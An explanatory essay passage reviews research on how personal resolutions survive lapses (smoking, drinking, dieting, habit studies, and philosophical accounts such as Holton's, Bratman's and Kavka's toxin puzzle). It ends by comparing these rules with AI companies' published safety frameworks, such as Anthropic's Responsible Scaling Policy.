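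A strict rule is better where good exceptions are rare and bad excuses are common, as with heroin, or with alcohol for someone who has often failed to stop at two drinks. A flexible rule is easier to justify where total abstinence is impossible or where good reasons for an exception come up often. Exercise often presents such reasons. For example, a runner with a fever should stay home, and can check the excuse with a thermometer.

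People also differ in how much they stake on each choice. Ainslie notes that someone who is "just trying to cut down" may have frequent bad days without much harm to their willpower, while someone who treats every cigarette as a crucial test may give up completely after one. If a single breach ended a strict rule for a year, it would do as much harm as 73 lapses under a looser one. Someone who chooses the strict rule because they doubt their willpower needs to be fairly sure they won't break it, or that they could start again soon if they did.

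## What happens after real lapses

A strict rule is more likely to work for people who can start again after breaking it. Most of the evidence on how often people do so comes from smokers, because researchers can count cigarettes, test breath for carbon monoxide and follow many people who have made the same resolution. *Tobacco in Australia* (2023), a review of research on smoking, concludes that most lapses ultimately lead to relapse, meaning a return to regular smoking. *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* (Kirchner, 2008) puts the share of lapsers who eventually relapse at 85 to 95%.

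Those figures don't show that the lapse caused the relapse. Every relapse has to begin with a first cigarette, so lapses and relapses would be correlated even if that cigarette had no effect on later smoking.

### How quickly smokers go back

Kirchner analysed the diaries of 305 heavy smokers in a nicotine patch trial who had gone at least 24 hours without a cigarette. They used palm-top computers to record each lapse, and how they felt about it, as soon as they could. The computers prompted them every evening to report any cigarettes they had left out, and the clinic tested their breath at least once a week. During the seven-week study, 203 of them smoked again.

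Only 28 of those 203 people, or 14%, relapsed in that time. Kirchner defined relapse as smoking five cigarettes a day for three days in a row. Their relapses began an average of 18 days after the first lapse. The other 175 lapsed about eight times each, and a third of them smoked on at least ten occasions without meeting that definition. One cigarette did not usually end the attempt immediately, but the follow-up was short, the definition was strict and everyone was receiving treatment, so many of the 175 probably relapsed later.

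The lapses did come faster. Over the first five, each lapse came about 23% faster than the one before, and over the next five, about 10% faster. After the tenth, the pace levelled off at roughly one lapse a day. Kirchner's statistical model accounted for some people lapsing faster than others throughout, so the acceleration isn't just due to those people supplying most of the data. The pattern looks more like gradual erosion than sudden collapse. Ainslie's loop of lapses and falling confidence would produce it, but so would the body getting used to nicotine again.

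### The abstinence violation effect

In 1985, the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon gave the best-known account of why lapses lead to relapse. They proposed that breaking a resolution to abstain can set off self-blame, a loss of confidence and bad feelings, which together make the next lapse more likely. They called this the abstinence violation effect. It should be strongest when people attribute the lapse to something lasting and general in themselves, such as a lack of willpower. The effect should be weaker for a smoker who attributes the lapse to an unusually awful evening.

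Because the effect is a claim about what drives relapse, it predicts that among people who have already lapsed, those who react worst will smoke again soonest. The fact that people relapse does not by itself imply this. Marlatt and Gordon's account overlaps with Ainslie's, but Ainslie's requires only a loss of confidence. In his theory, guilt could even help if it means the person still thinks there is something to lose.

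In 1987 Susan Curry, Marlatt and Gordon reported that smokers who had relapsed put more blame on internal, lasting and general causes than smokers who had slipped and then stopped again did. That fits the prediction, but knowing how an attempt ended may affect how people explain their first cigarette. Diaries largely avoid this problem. In *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* (Shiffman and colleagues, 1997), 105 people who had just lapsed and 35 who were still abstaining recorded their reactions within minutes. Lapses did make people feel worse, so the reaction is real, but this doesn't establish whether it leads to more smoking.

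Kirchner's results on this are mixed. None of the reactions to a first lapse predicted who would relapse, although with only 28 relapses the study could have missed a modest effect. Confidence did predict how soon the next lapse came. Participants rated their confidence in abstaining from 0 to 10, and each extra point after the latest lapse went with a 5% lower rate of lapsing again. At that rate, someone with a rating of 7 would lapse at a rate about a quarter lower than someone with a rating of 2. Wanting to give up the attempt predicted faster lapses.

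Contrary to what Marlatt and Gordon expected, when people felt guiltier after one lapse than after the previous one, they tended to take longer to lapse again. Self-blame also went with slower progress towards further lapses, and this link grew stronger as lapses accumulated. The only bad feeling that went with faster lapses was a general worsening of mood. However, the study measured blame crudely, with the question "Was the slip your fault?" People can accept that a cigarette was their fault without concluding that their will is weak. Kirchner accepts that the study therefore didn't properly test the part of the theory about willpower.

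Van Zundert, Ferguson and colleagues found a similar role for confidence among 149 adolescents who smoked daily and tried to quit. The adolescents recorded their confidence three times a day for a month around the attempt. Their confidence fell and fluctuated more after the first lapse, and those who were less confident when they lapsed were more likely to lapse again and to relapse. So confidence, the component of the abstinence violation effect that matters most to Ainslie, has the best support.

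But low confidence may predict a lapse without causing it. A smoker who expects a dreadful week might report low confidence and then smoke because the week was dreadful. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, a 2011 review, describes diary studies in which confidence was already lower on the day before a lapse. Ainslie would expect this, since doubt can weaken a rule before anyone breaks it. A bad week that both lowered people's confidence and made them smoke would produce the same pattern in the diaries.

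### Was it the lapse at all?

Four explanations predict that people who lapse will go on to smoke more. The lapse may lower their confidence, or the nicotine may revive their craving. A stressful period may cause both the first cigarette and the later ones. Or the people who lapse may be those who would have failed anyway. An experimenter can separate these explanations by assigning lapses at random, or by persuading people that they have lapsed without giving them the drug.

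| Explanation | If chance decides who smokes | If people wrongly believe they have had the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lost confidence | Little effect, unless people take the cigarette as their own failure | More use, if they take it as their own failure |
| The drug's own effect | More smoking afterwards | No effect |
| A stressful week | No effect | No effect |
| People who would have failed anyway | No effect | No effect |

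Shadel, Martino and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment in *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011). Sixty-three smokers went 48 hours without a cigarette. About half of them, chosen at random, then smoked two cigarettes of their favourite brand in half an hour while the others waited. Over the next fortnight, those who had smoked relapsed at about twice the rate of those who hadn't, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 4.35).

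*Lower Self-Efficacy And Greater Depressive Symptoms Predict Greater Failure To Recover* (2020) describes a similar experiment with a single cigarette. Its 54 daily smokers first earned money for abstaining for two days. Some were then randomly assigned to smoke one cigarette, and everyone could earn more by abstaining for another three days. Those who had smoked the cigarette were 2.5 times as likely to smoke again in the first 24 hours as those who hadn't.

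Because the two groups differed only by chance, neither stress nor weaker self-control can easily explain these results. A lapse does make further smoking more likely, at least in the short run. But this only weakly supports the theory of precedent. The participants smoked because an experimenter told them to, so their smoking revealed almost nothing about their willpower. The simplest explanation is the nicotine, and Shadel and colleagues found that surges in craving accounted for part of the effect.

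According to the biological account in *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction*, a cigarette first suppresses craving, and the brain responds by undoing the adjustments that had kept craving down during abstinence. Craving then returns, perhaps almost as strongly as when the person first quit. That would explain why a smoker can feel fine after the cigarette and desperate the next day, even if their beliefs about themselves haven't changed.

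Confidence may still have played a part in the 2020 experiment. The cigarette did much more damage to people who had reported low confidence after quitting, before they were randomly assigned to smoke or not. In the running example, a more confident person had a stake of 13.9 and a less confident one had a stake of 11.4. If a cigarette raises the temptation from 10 to 12, the first person keeps the rule and the second breaks it. Nicotine and lost confidence could easily work together in this way. However, the experimenters didn't vary confidence, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The cigarette also did more damage to people with more symptoms of depression, so low confidence may have been a sign of something else.

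Nicotine patches provide another test. *Analyzing Milestones in Smoking Cessation* (Shiffman, Scharf and colleagues, 2006) compared 188 smokers on a high-dose patch with 136 on a placebo. Kirchner's diaries came from the same trial. He found that people on the active patch moved from one lapse to the next at about half the rate of people on the placebo, and relapsed at less than a quarter of the rate. But after he adjusted for other influences, the patch made no significant difference to how people reacted to their lapses. If self-blame and despair were the main reason one lapse led to more, a treatment that didn't change them should not have helped so much.

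Each extra cigarette that people smoked during a lapse lowered their confidence slightly, by a quarter of a point, but was also associated with a slightly longer wait before the next lapse. Nicotine and the loss of confidence should both have shortened that wait, so neither fully explains when people lapse again. Perhaps people who smoke three cigarettes during a lapse are satisfied for longer.

Stress and selection also matter outside the laboratory, even though they can't explain the experiments. Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023) reviewed 61 diary studies in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*. Pooling results from 19 of them, they found that the same person was more likely to lapse when cravings were strong or cues to smoke were present. Someone who faces both throughout a week can therefore lapse several times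 without the first lapse causing the rest. On selection, *Postcessation Cigarette Use* (1990) followed 129 people for two years after a programme to quit, and 92 of them smoked again. The speed at which those 92 went from a first cigarette to daily smoking was related to their confidence before treatment, which a later lapse can't have caused.

There may also be a slower process that doesn't start with a lapse. *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of ex-smokers in Australia, Canada, England and the United States to examine whether people tire of the effort of not smoking. The journal's summary, *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort*, reports that among almost 2,000 ex-smokers, most of whom had quit years before, those more worn down by constant vigilance were more likely to relapse, however long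 ago they had quit. These people may smoke their first cigarette because the rule had already become too tiring to keep.

### Believing one has had a drink

Alcohol lends itself to the other kind of experiment because vodka is hard to taste in tonic water. In 1973 Marlatt, Barbara Demming and John Reid gave 32 alcoholics and 32 social drinkers either vodka and tonic or plain tonic, and told them, truthfully or not, which one they were getting. The participants rated the drinks in a supposed taste test and could drink as much as they liked. Those who believed they were drinking alcohol drank more, whether or not the drinks contained any. Ainslie says that craving similarly follows the belief that one has drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself, and cites a 1977 paper by Stephen Maisto, Rachel Lauerman and Vincent Adesso.

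These results count against the old idea that one sip triggers an irresistible physical need, but they are much weaker evidence about broken rules. The alcoholics in the 1973 experiment weren't trying to abstain, and the social drinkers had no reason to, so a drink was not a lapse for any of them. People may drink more of what they believe is vodka because they like vodka better than tonic.

Maisto and Connors later tested ordinary drinkers by giving some of them enough alcohol to reach a blood level of 0.06% and then offering them more drinks in a taste test. The amount of alcohol they chose did not depend significantly on what they had been told or what they had actually drunk. The theory of precedent would predict this too, because people with no rule have no stake to lose. A better experiment would use abstainers who wrongly believed they had broken their resolution, but few researchers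 would want to deceive recovering alcoholics in this way.

### Dieters and milkshakes

Dieters are easier to experiment on. In 1975 Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave female students zero, one or two milkshakes, then asked them to taste and rate several kinds of ice cream, eating as much as they wanted. A questionnaire identified some of the students as "restrained eaters", who worried about their weight and tried to limit their food. These students ate more ice cream after a milkshake, while the others ate less. Herman and Janet Polivy called this the "what-the-hell" effect, after the thought that the diet is ruined anyway.

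Polivy went on to show that the belief matters more than the calories. She gave people puddings, telling some that their pudding was high in calories and others that it was low. Restrained eaters ate more afterwards if they believed they'd had the high-calorie pudding, whether or not they had. The physical effects of sugar and fat can't explain this, and neither can a stressful week.

As in the cigarette experiments, the experimenter made the choice, so a student who drank the milkshake she was handed learned nothing about her willpower. The result therefore doesn't prove that a lapse ends a rule by destroying confidence. If the student's rule limits what she eats each day and the milkshake has already broken it, eating ice cream that day does no further damage to the rule. This is closer to Ainslie's lapse districts, with midnight as the boundary, than to a general loss of faith in the diet.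 It also predicts that she will resume the diet the next morning.

Dieters' behavior outside the laboratory supports the less gloomy interpretation. In two diary studies published by Janet Tomiyama, Traci Mann and colleagues in 2009, dieters recorded what they ate in daily life. They did not overeat after breaking their diets, even in a study where they drank a milkshake in the laboratory and then went about their normal day. Dieters may underreport what they eat, especially when they are ashamed of it. But laboratory taste tests are also unlike daily life, because they provide unlimited free ice cream and a scientific reason to eat it. The what-the-hell effect seems to be real in the right setting for about half an hour after a lapse, but there is little sign that it usually disrupts the diet for the rest of the week.

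### Missed days and planned slack

Lapses in good habits can be studied without the added effects of a drug. In a study published in 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose something simple to do every day after a regular cue, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch, and to report for twelve weeks how automatic it felt. The often-quoted figure of 66 days to form a habit is the study's median, and the range was 18 to 254 days. Missing a single day made no material difference to how the habit developed.

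This is hard to reconcile with William James's image of habit as a ball of string that one slip unwinds. Ainslie replies that drinking water with lunch is only a routine. Nobody is tempted to skip it, so there is no bargain between present and future motives that a missed day could upset. He has a point, but it means the theory should apply only to habits that people have to defend against a real temptation, and many of the things people resolve to do every day don't involve one.

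Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu studied whether it helps to allow for failure in advance. In one of their experiments, people could earn money each day for a week by doing a tedious online task, with a bonus for meeting a goal. One group's goal was to do the task on all seven days, and another's was to do it on five. A third group had the seven-day goal but could use two "emergency" skip days. This group also needed only five days of work to meet its goal, yet 53% of its members did so, compared with 26% of the five-day group and 21% of the seven-day group.

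The skip days worked because they made a missed day an allowed exception instead of a lapse, and because there were only two of them. People tend to be reluctant to use up an emergency reserve, so they keep going on days when someone with a five-day goal would take the day off. If they do miss a day, the rule allows it, so they have no reason to doubt their willpower. Doing a paid clicking task for a week is very different from giving up heroin, but the result suggests that a small, fixed allowance can be easier to keep to than either a loose rule or one with no exceptions.

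In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a much larger trial, in which more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain received one of 54 four-week programmes or none. The most successful programme encouraged people to recover from lapses rather than trying to prevent them. It paid a bonus worth a few cents to people who came back after missing a planned workout, and raised weekly visits by 27%. The best result out of 54 is usually partly luck, so the true effect is probably smaller.

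Making recovery easier raises q, the chance of keeping a rule after a breach, and so lowers the stakes of breaking it. People should then lapse more readily but recover more often. Curry, Marlatt and Gordon found almost exactly this pattern in *A Comparison of Alternative Theoretical Approaches to Smoking Cessation and Relapse*. They randomly assigned smokers to a traditional programme that insisted on absolute abstinence or to one that aimed to prevent relapse by gradually teaching the skills of not smoking. Smokers in the second programme lapsed sooner but were more likely to quit again during the following year. After a year, about the same number of people in each group were abstinent.

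The programmes differed in more than their attitude to lapses, so this can't show that q was responsible, but it suggests that neither attitude is better for everyone. Some ex-smokers rely on the belief that they could not recover from a lapse. In interviews for *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse*, people who had switched to e-cigarettes recalled earlier attempts to quit in which an occasional cigarette soon became ten a day. One said that after smoking again "I would just be straight back into it", and beliefs like this helped some of them stay off cigarettes. They may be too pessimistic about what one cigarette would do, but the belief gives them less reason to test it.

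### When smoking is out of the question

If doubt about a rule makes temptation worse, complete certainty should make it milder. Many Orthodox Jews who smoke heavily on other days abstain with that certainty every Sabbath, when religious law forbids lighting a fire. In a 2005 study, Reuven Dar and colleagues compared such smokers' craving on the Sabbath with their craving on a working day when they had agreed not to smoke. The smokers craved cigarettes less on the Sabbath, although they were just as deprived of nicotine. Because the same people took part on both days, the difference can't be due to devout smokers being less addicted.

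In 2010 Dar and colleagues asked flight attendants who smoked to rate their craving during short and long flights. Craving rose as landing approached. Near the end of a short flight it was much stronger than after the same time on a long flight, when the attendants had gone just as long without a cigarette but still had hours to go. Their craving depended heavily on when they expected to be able to smoke.

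Neither group relied on a purely personal rule, since the attendants obeyed an airline's rule and Sabbath observers answer to a community and a God. The studies also didn't examine what happens after someone breaks such a rule. But they make it harder to separate craving from confidence as explanations of relapse. A smoker who has just had a first cigarette knows that smoking is possible again, and that knowledge may bring back some of the craving that Shadel and colleagues measured. Researchers could find out how much by comparing real cigarettes with nicotine-free ones that smokers believed to be real.

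## Other explanations of how resolutions hold

Other philosophers and psychologists explain how resolutions hold without referring to people's predictions of their own later choices, so they disagree with Ainslie about what follows a lapse. Suppose a woman has resolved not to drink on weeknights, and on Tuesday she has two glasses of wine. If Ainslie is right, she is more likely to drink on Wednesday because she is now less confident that she will keep her resolution. Several of his rivals would see no reason for Wednesday to be harder than usual.

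*Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) divides willpower into two methods. In suppression, people keep a temptation out of mind or refuse to weigh it. In resolve, they weigh it but treat the choice as a test case for many other choices. Twenty-six commentators responded, and Ainslie's *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021) notes that none of them seemed to dispute hyperbolic discounting, though some thought other models could make the same predictions. Don Ross's *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight and that people also have to learn to manage uncertainty.

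### Keeping the question closed

Richard Holton, in *How is strength of will possible?* (2003), defines weakness of will as "failure to persist in one's resolutions". On his view, a resolution works because the person doesn't reopen the question. Michael Bratman had argued in the 1980s that intentions in general have this kind of stability, which *The Normative Power of Resolutions* describes as resistance to reconsideration.

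The best argument for this view is that temptation changes people's judgment as well as their desires. At seven on Tuesday evening, the woman wants wine, and she may also sincerely believe that a glass would do her good after such a day. If she reconsiders her resolution then, she will judge badly, however careful she is. Holton therefore thinks that a resolution includes a further intention not to let temptation change one's mind.

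On this account, she drank on Tuesday because she reopened the question. If she treats the resolution as still in force on Wednesday, the lapse need not weaken it. But the lapse might give her a good reason to reconsider. Some philosophers would allow a resolute person to drop a plan after learning something unexpected that would have counted against adopting it, and she might have learned that she can't get through a Tuesday without wine. The rule could then end after one lapse because she reviewed it sensibly and found it unrealistic.

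Ainslie classes Holton's method as a sophisticated form of suppression, and compares it to Ignatius Loyola's advice to avoid imagining sinful acts. He accepts that suppression is useful for a short time, as when it stops someone who has decided to jump over a puddle from only half jumping. But people can always ask whether keeping a question closed is still worth the effort, so he doubts that suppression alone can sustain a resolution for months. Two commentators, Maik Bieleke and Wanja Wolff, add that boredom makes suppression harder and prompts people to look for something more rewarding. They regard boredom as useful in this role because it helps people abandon goals that are no longer worthwhile.

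*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) makes the related objection that the further intention is just as vulnerable to temptation as the original one. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace the further intention with a desire. Holton answers that people hold out by using a separate faculty of willpower, which takes effort, rather than by adding another intention or desire to outweigh the temptation.

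A technique from Alcoholics Anonymous is harder for Holton to explain. Pamela Acquaro and Richard Sosis describe "playing the tape through", in which a member with a craving imagines a relapse from the first sip to its consequences, such as arrest or hospitalization, then imagines staying sober and compares the two. Holton accepts that people can rehearse their reasons for a resolution without reconsidering it, but in this exercise they also weigh the pleasure and relief of drinking. If weighing a temptation were as dangerous as he believes, the exercise should often end in a drink. Acquaro and Sosis say that alcoholics who complete it often choose abstinence, but give no success rate.

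### Regret and governing oneself

Bratman, who objected that a person's successive selves cannot retaliate against each other, later gave regret a larger role. On this view, the woman may reconsider on Tuesday evening, but she should also consider how she will see the choice afterwards. She can expect that on Wednesday she will regret the wine if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses it. If she cares about governing her own life over time, that later view gives her a reason to refuse now. Bratman calls this "rational pressure in favor of constancy".

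She still has that reason to refuse after a lapse, because she would regret drinking on Wednesday just as much as she regretted drinking on Tuesday. The rule is in danger only if she stops expecting to regret breaking it, perhaps because she woke up on Wednesday feeling well.

Regret could deter her even if her choice set no precedent. In the running example, the temptation is worth 10 and a cost that arrives tomorrow counts for half its value today, so a regret worth 20 tomorrow would be enough to stop her, though it is less clear why two glasses of wine should cause that much regret. Ainslie suggests that the fear of regret might include fear for one's ability to keep resolutions, in which case Bratman's explanation partly depends on Ainslie's. Bratman can reply that people care about governing themselves for its own sake. Both motives are plausible, but only Ainslie's gives her less reason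 to refuse after she has lapsed.

### Patterns that have a value of their own

The psychologist Howard Rachlin thought people value whole patterns of behavior. He compared breaking a pattern to changing single notes in a symphony. A listener would object to the changes even if each new note sounded fine alone. Similarly, a month of sobriety can have a value that no single evening of it has.

In an experiment published in 1995, Eric Siegel and Rachlin found that pigeons usually took a smaller, sooner helping of food when a single peck determined which helping they got. When the pigeons had to peck 31 times and only the last peck counted, they took the larger, later helping much more often. They tended to start on the key for the larger helping and stay with it, although they were free to switch. Pigeons presumably don't predict their own behavior, so a pattern can apparently hold without such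 predictions. But the early pecks came when both rewards were further away, and hyperbolic discounters prefer the larger reward at that point. A run of 31 pecks is also much shorter than a resolution such as a month of sobriety.

For Rachlin, a lapse does harm by spoiling the pattern. Someone who drinks after 300 sober days spoils a longer pattern than someone who drinks after three, and the next day has only a short, new one to protect. This would explain why people sometimes give up after losing a long streak, even if they don't doubt their willpower.

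Ainslie asks what gives a pattern its advantage over a single choice. Rachlin's comparison doesn't explain why the woman sees Tuesday's wine as part of a sober month at the moment she would rather see it as one drink. People do value some patterns more than the sum of their parts, as they do in music, and Rachlin could offer this as an answer. But people also break patterns they value, so he would still need to explain when they keep to them.

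### Willpower as a limited strength

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with practice. In their experiments, people who had worked on one unattractive task gave up sooner on another that required similar self-control. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton uses such evidence to argue that resisting temptation consumes willpower.

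The theory offers a simple explanation of why people lapse at the end of a hard day, but it implies that a single lapse does almost nothing to end a rule. Giving in takes no strength, so after a night's rest the woman should be as strong on Wednesday as she was before the lapse, apart from a little lost practice. If she drinks again, it is probably because she had another hard day.

The main evidence for the theory has replicated poorly. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a replication by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and the average effect was close to zero. Some researchers still dispute the methods of such replications. The comparison to a muscle also has a problem. Mark Muraven, who had worked with Baumeister, found that people who merely expected a demanding task lost as much self-control as people who had already done one. Ainslie thinks this rules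 out literal exhaustion. Muraven answers that people conserve their strength, like runners who hold back for the last mile. But holding back is a decision about what deserves the effort, and Ainslie concludes that people become less willing to make the effort rather than running low on willpower.

The failed replications weaken Holton's claim that willpower gets used up, but people could still keep resolutions by not reconsidering them. Ainslie thinks that resolve takes no effort when people are sure they will keep a rule, and cites the smokers who feel little craving on the Sabbath. Massin and Gauchot (2021) disagree in *Resolve is always effortful*. They argue that such people are no longer using resolve, because their earlier efforts have given them a habit.

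### Habit

Some psychologists now recommend good habits as the best form of self-control, because established habits do not require a struggle. They can cite the finding that people who rate their own self-control highly report fewer troublesome desires and use deliberate self-control less often. Inzlicht and Friese, in *Willpower is overrated*, add that studies of everyday life have produced conflicting results on how well resistance works. In one, people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time.

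If habits grow through repetition, one omission should make little difference. This fits Phillippa Lally's finding that missing a day barely slowed people who were trying to form simple habits. A woman who has walked past the wine shop on 200 evenings would hardly weaken her habit by going in once.

Ainslie replies that repetition alone doesn't bind people to a behavior. Most attempts to make people's behavior resistant to new learning by repeating it have failed, and anyone can take a different route to work by paying attention. He distinguishes routines like the usual route to work from what he calls good habits, such as running every morning. A runner often feels a rush of pleasure when a storm cancels her run, which suggests that she doesn't simply prefer running, yet she feels uneasy about skipping it without an excuse. Ainslie thinks good habits depend less on the number of repetitions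 than on how rarely the person lapses without an excuse. In his view, they are personal rules that the person is no longer seriously tempted to break.

Angela Duckworth and colleagues caution against merging habits with personal rules. They suggest that the similarities between plans, personal rules and habits may conceal "antagonistic underlying processes". The runner's unease supports Ainslie's account of that kind of habit, but someone who never thinks about wine on a weeknight may no longer be relying on an intertemporal bargain.

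### The toxin puzzle

On Ainslie's theory, people sometimes keep an intention because abandoning it would damage their faith in their other intentions. A philosophical puzzle tests how far that reason can go. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight. If you have the intention, the money is in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink.

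By tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and because you know this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that people's reasons limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular diagnosis that the prize is the wrong kind of reason, because it gives you a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink.

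Most of the rival theories don't help you win the money in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Greater strength of will doesn't help, and Kavka's character grits his teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" in vain. Refusing to reconsider protects an intention you already have, but here you can't form one. Bratman's appeal to regret explains why this case differs from an ordinary temptation. The woman who refuses wine on Tuesday is glad of it on Wednesday, whereas someone who drinks the toxin after receiving the money gets only a day of illness from drinking it.

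Ainslie's solution is to put the credibility of your future intentions at stake. If you believed that pouring the toxin away would make you doubt your other resolutions, you would have a reason to drink it tomorrow, so tonight you could sincerely intend to drink it. *Resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) calls this stake a "private side bet", Ainslie's early term for it. The billionaire's contract forbids you to arrange external incentives, such as a bet with somebody else, but this bet is internal.

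Critics can object that it still adds an incentive the puzzle was meant to exclude. Kavka says a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never breaking one, but he stipulates that you are not such a person. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects the argument from self-promises, because intending to do something is not the same as promising yourself to do it.

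Ainslie's stake doesn't strictly require pride or a promise. You only have to use your present conduct to predict your later conduct, and Kavka never rules that out. But the stake seems too small, because pouring away a poison after you have been paid is little evidence that you will break a resolution about wine. By Ainslie's own standards it is almost a perfect exception, since such offers are rare and you can't arrange to receive one.

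His theory therefore works better if the offer is repeated. If the billionaire came back every week, pouring away one vial would lead you to expect to pour away the next. You could then no longer form the intention that earns next week's million, so you would have an excellent reason to drink. With a single offer, most people would probably fail to win the money, as Kavka thought.

### Do people foresee what a lapse will teach them?

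*Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) found that adults who did a boring task twice, a week apart, showed little awareness of how much the first session would teach them about the second. The 187 participants could earn money in two online sessions by moving sliders to set positions on up to 40 screens, each of which took over three minutes. Before the first session, they estimated how likely they were to complete at least 20 screens in neither session, in one or the other, or in both. They made a new forecast before the second session.

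The economists analysed 168 participants, excluding those the experiment had bound to an earlier choice. In advance, 70% chose a target of at least 20 screens for the first session, but only 54% completed that many. Of those who reached 20 screens in the first session, 73% did so again in the next, compared with 9% of the others.

People learned more from a poor first session than they had expected to. Those who fell short had originally put their chance of reaching 20 screens in the second session at 37%. Their early estimates implied that a poor first session would lower this to 30%, but it fell to 18%. Among all participants whose estimates allowed the comparison, forecasts improved eight times as much as expected. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann point out that people who underestimate how much they will learn may fail to use the kind of self-control that Ainslie describes.

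Ainslie replies that the participants probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions, which is a fair limit on the result. But if people with resolutions have the same blind spot, they are in the worst position the theory allows, because the prospect of losing confidence does little to deter the first lapse and they still lose confidence after it.

What participants learned also carried over to a different task. About half of them switched from sliders to counting zeroes in the second session, and they learned as much from the first session as those who kept the same task. This fits Ainslie's view that failure in one activity can lower confidence in another. But part of what participants learned may have been how tedious they found such work, rather than how much self-control they had. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann proposed a follow-up experiment in *Pre-analysis plan* to separate the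 two.

Experience might correct the blind spot about effort, even if it doesn't correct the one about learning. In the published version, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) conclude that people learn from their past conduct without bias and would eventually stop overestimating how much they will do.

### Observations that would separate the theories

Asking people why they resisted will not settle whether they were bargaining. Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter imagine participants who refuse chocolate only because they foresee its small downside, without considering their own later conduct. Ainslie could still say that these people were bargaining without knowing it, so Bulley and Schacter complain that his model is hard to disprove. Evidence about what people do after different kinds of lapse would be more useful.

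One test would vary why people miss a run. Researchers could recruit people who have resolved to run every morning, then randomly assign some to miss a run because the track is closed and others to receive a tempting offer to stay in bed. They would then compare how often each group runs over the next fortnight, including people who refused the offer, so that differences between those who accept and those who refuse don't distort the result.

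| What sustains the rule | After a run missed because the track was closed | After a run skipped for no good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Little change | More skipping, if confidence falls |
| Keeping the question closed | Little change | More skipping only if the runner keeps reopening it |
| Expected regret | Little change | Little change while the runner still expects regret |
| The value of the pattern | More skipping, if the gap spoils the pattern | More skipping |
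| Limited strength | Little change | Little change once the runner has rested |
| Habit | Very slight weakening | The same slight weakening |

Rachlin could describe the pattern as running whenever the track is open, so his prediction depends on how the runner sees the pattern. Precedent and habit are easier to tell apart. Researchers could also compare two runners, one who has run on 300 mornings but often skipped without an excuse, and one who has run on 30 and never skipped. Ainslie should expect the second to keep running more reliably, while a theory based on repetition would predict that the first will.

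Regret and confidence are harder to separate because a lapse usually affects both. In Kirchner's diary data, guilt and confidence both predicted the timing of the next lapse, so both may matter. An experiment could try to restore smokers' confidence after a lapse without reducing their regret. If those smokers then lapsed at least as often as other smokers, that would count against Ainslie.

Brain imaging might help distinguish resolve from suppression. When people resist a temptation, activity usually rises in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Disrupting that region makes people choose smaller, sooner rewards more often, although it doesn't change how much they value the rewards. In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, the region was less active when men had bound themselves in advance to wait for a better picture. Ainslie predicts a similar drop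 when people rely on resolve, because they should need less suppression to be just as patient. But a drop could also mean the behavior had become a habit.

Bulley and Schacter suggest studying people with damage to the hippocampus, which impairs their ability to imagine the future. If forming a resolution requires people to picture their later failures, these patients should find it hard to form one but easier to maintain good habits they already have.

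## What AI companies did when their own safety lines came due

Several AI companies have published rules for their own future conduct. Like personal rules, these rely mostly on their makers to enforce them. A company's safety framework lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the precautions it will take if they do. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish these frameworks, but each company still largely chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can rewrite the text. The best-documented case of a company nearing a threshold is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

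Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, explains that it built the original around "if-then" commitments. Each one required a set of safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. The safeguards included filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its models at the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and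 above largely undefined.

A commitment like this also has to cover cases where a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could build them faster than it could follow the required safety procedures. This was potentially the most damaging part of the policy for the company, since rivals could overtake it during a pause.

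A company can waive such a safety line for the current model or revise it for all future models. It can also lapse by simply failing to do what it promised.

### From an emergency clause to a rival clause

The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when AI could help prevent an imminent global catastrophe caused by a bad actor's reckless scaling.

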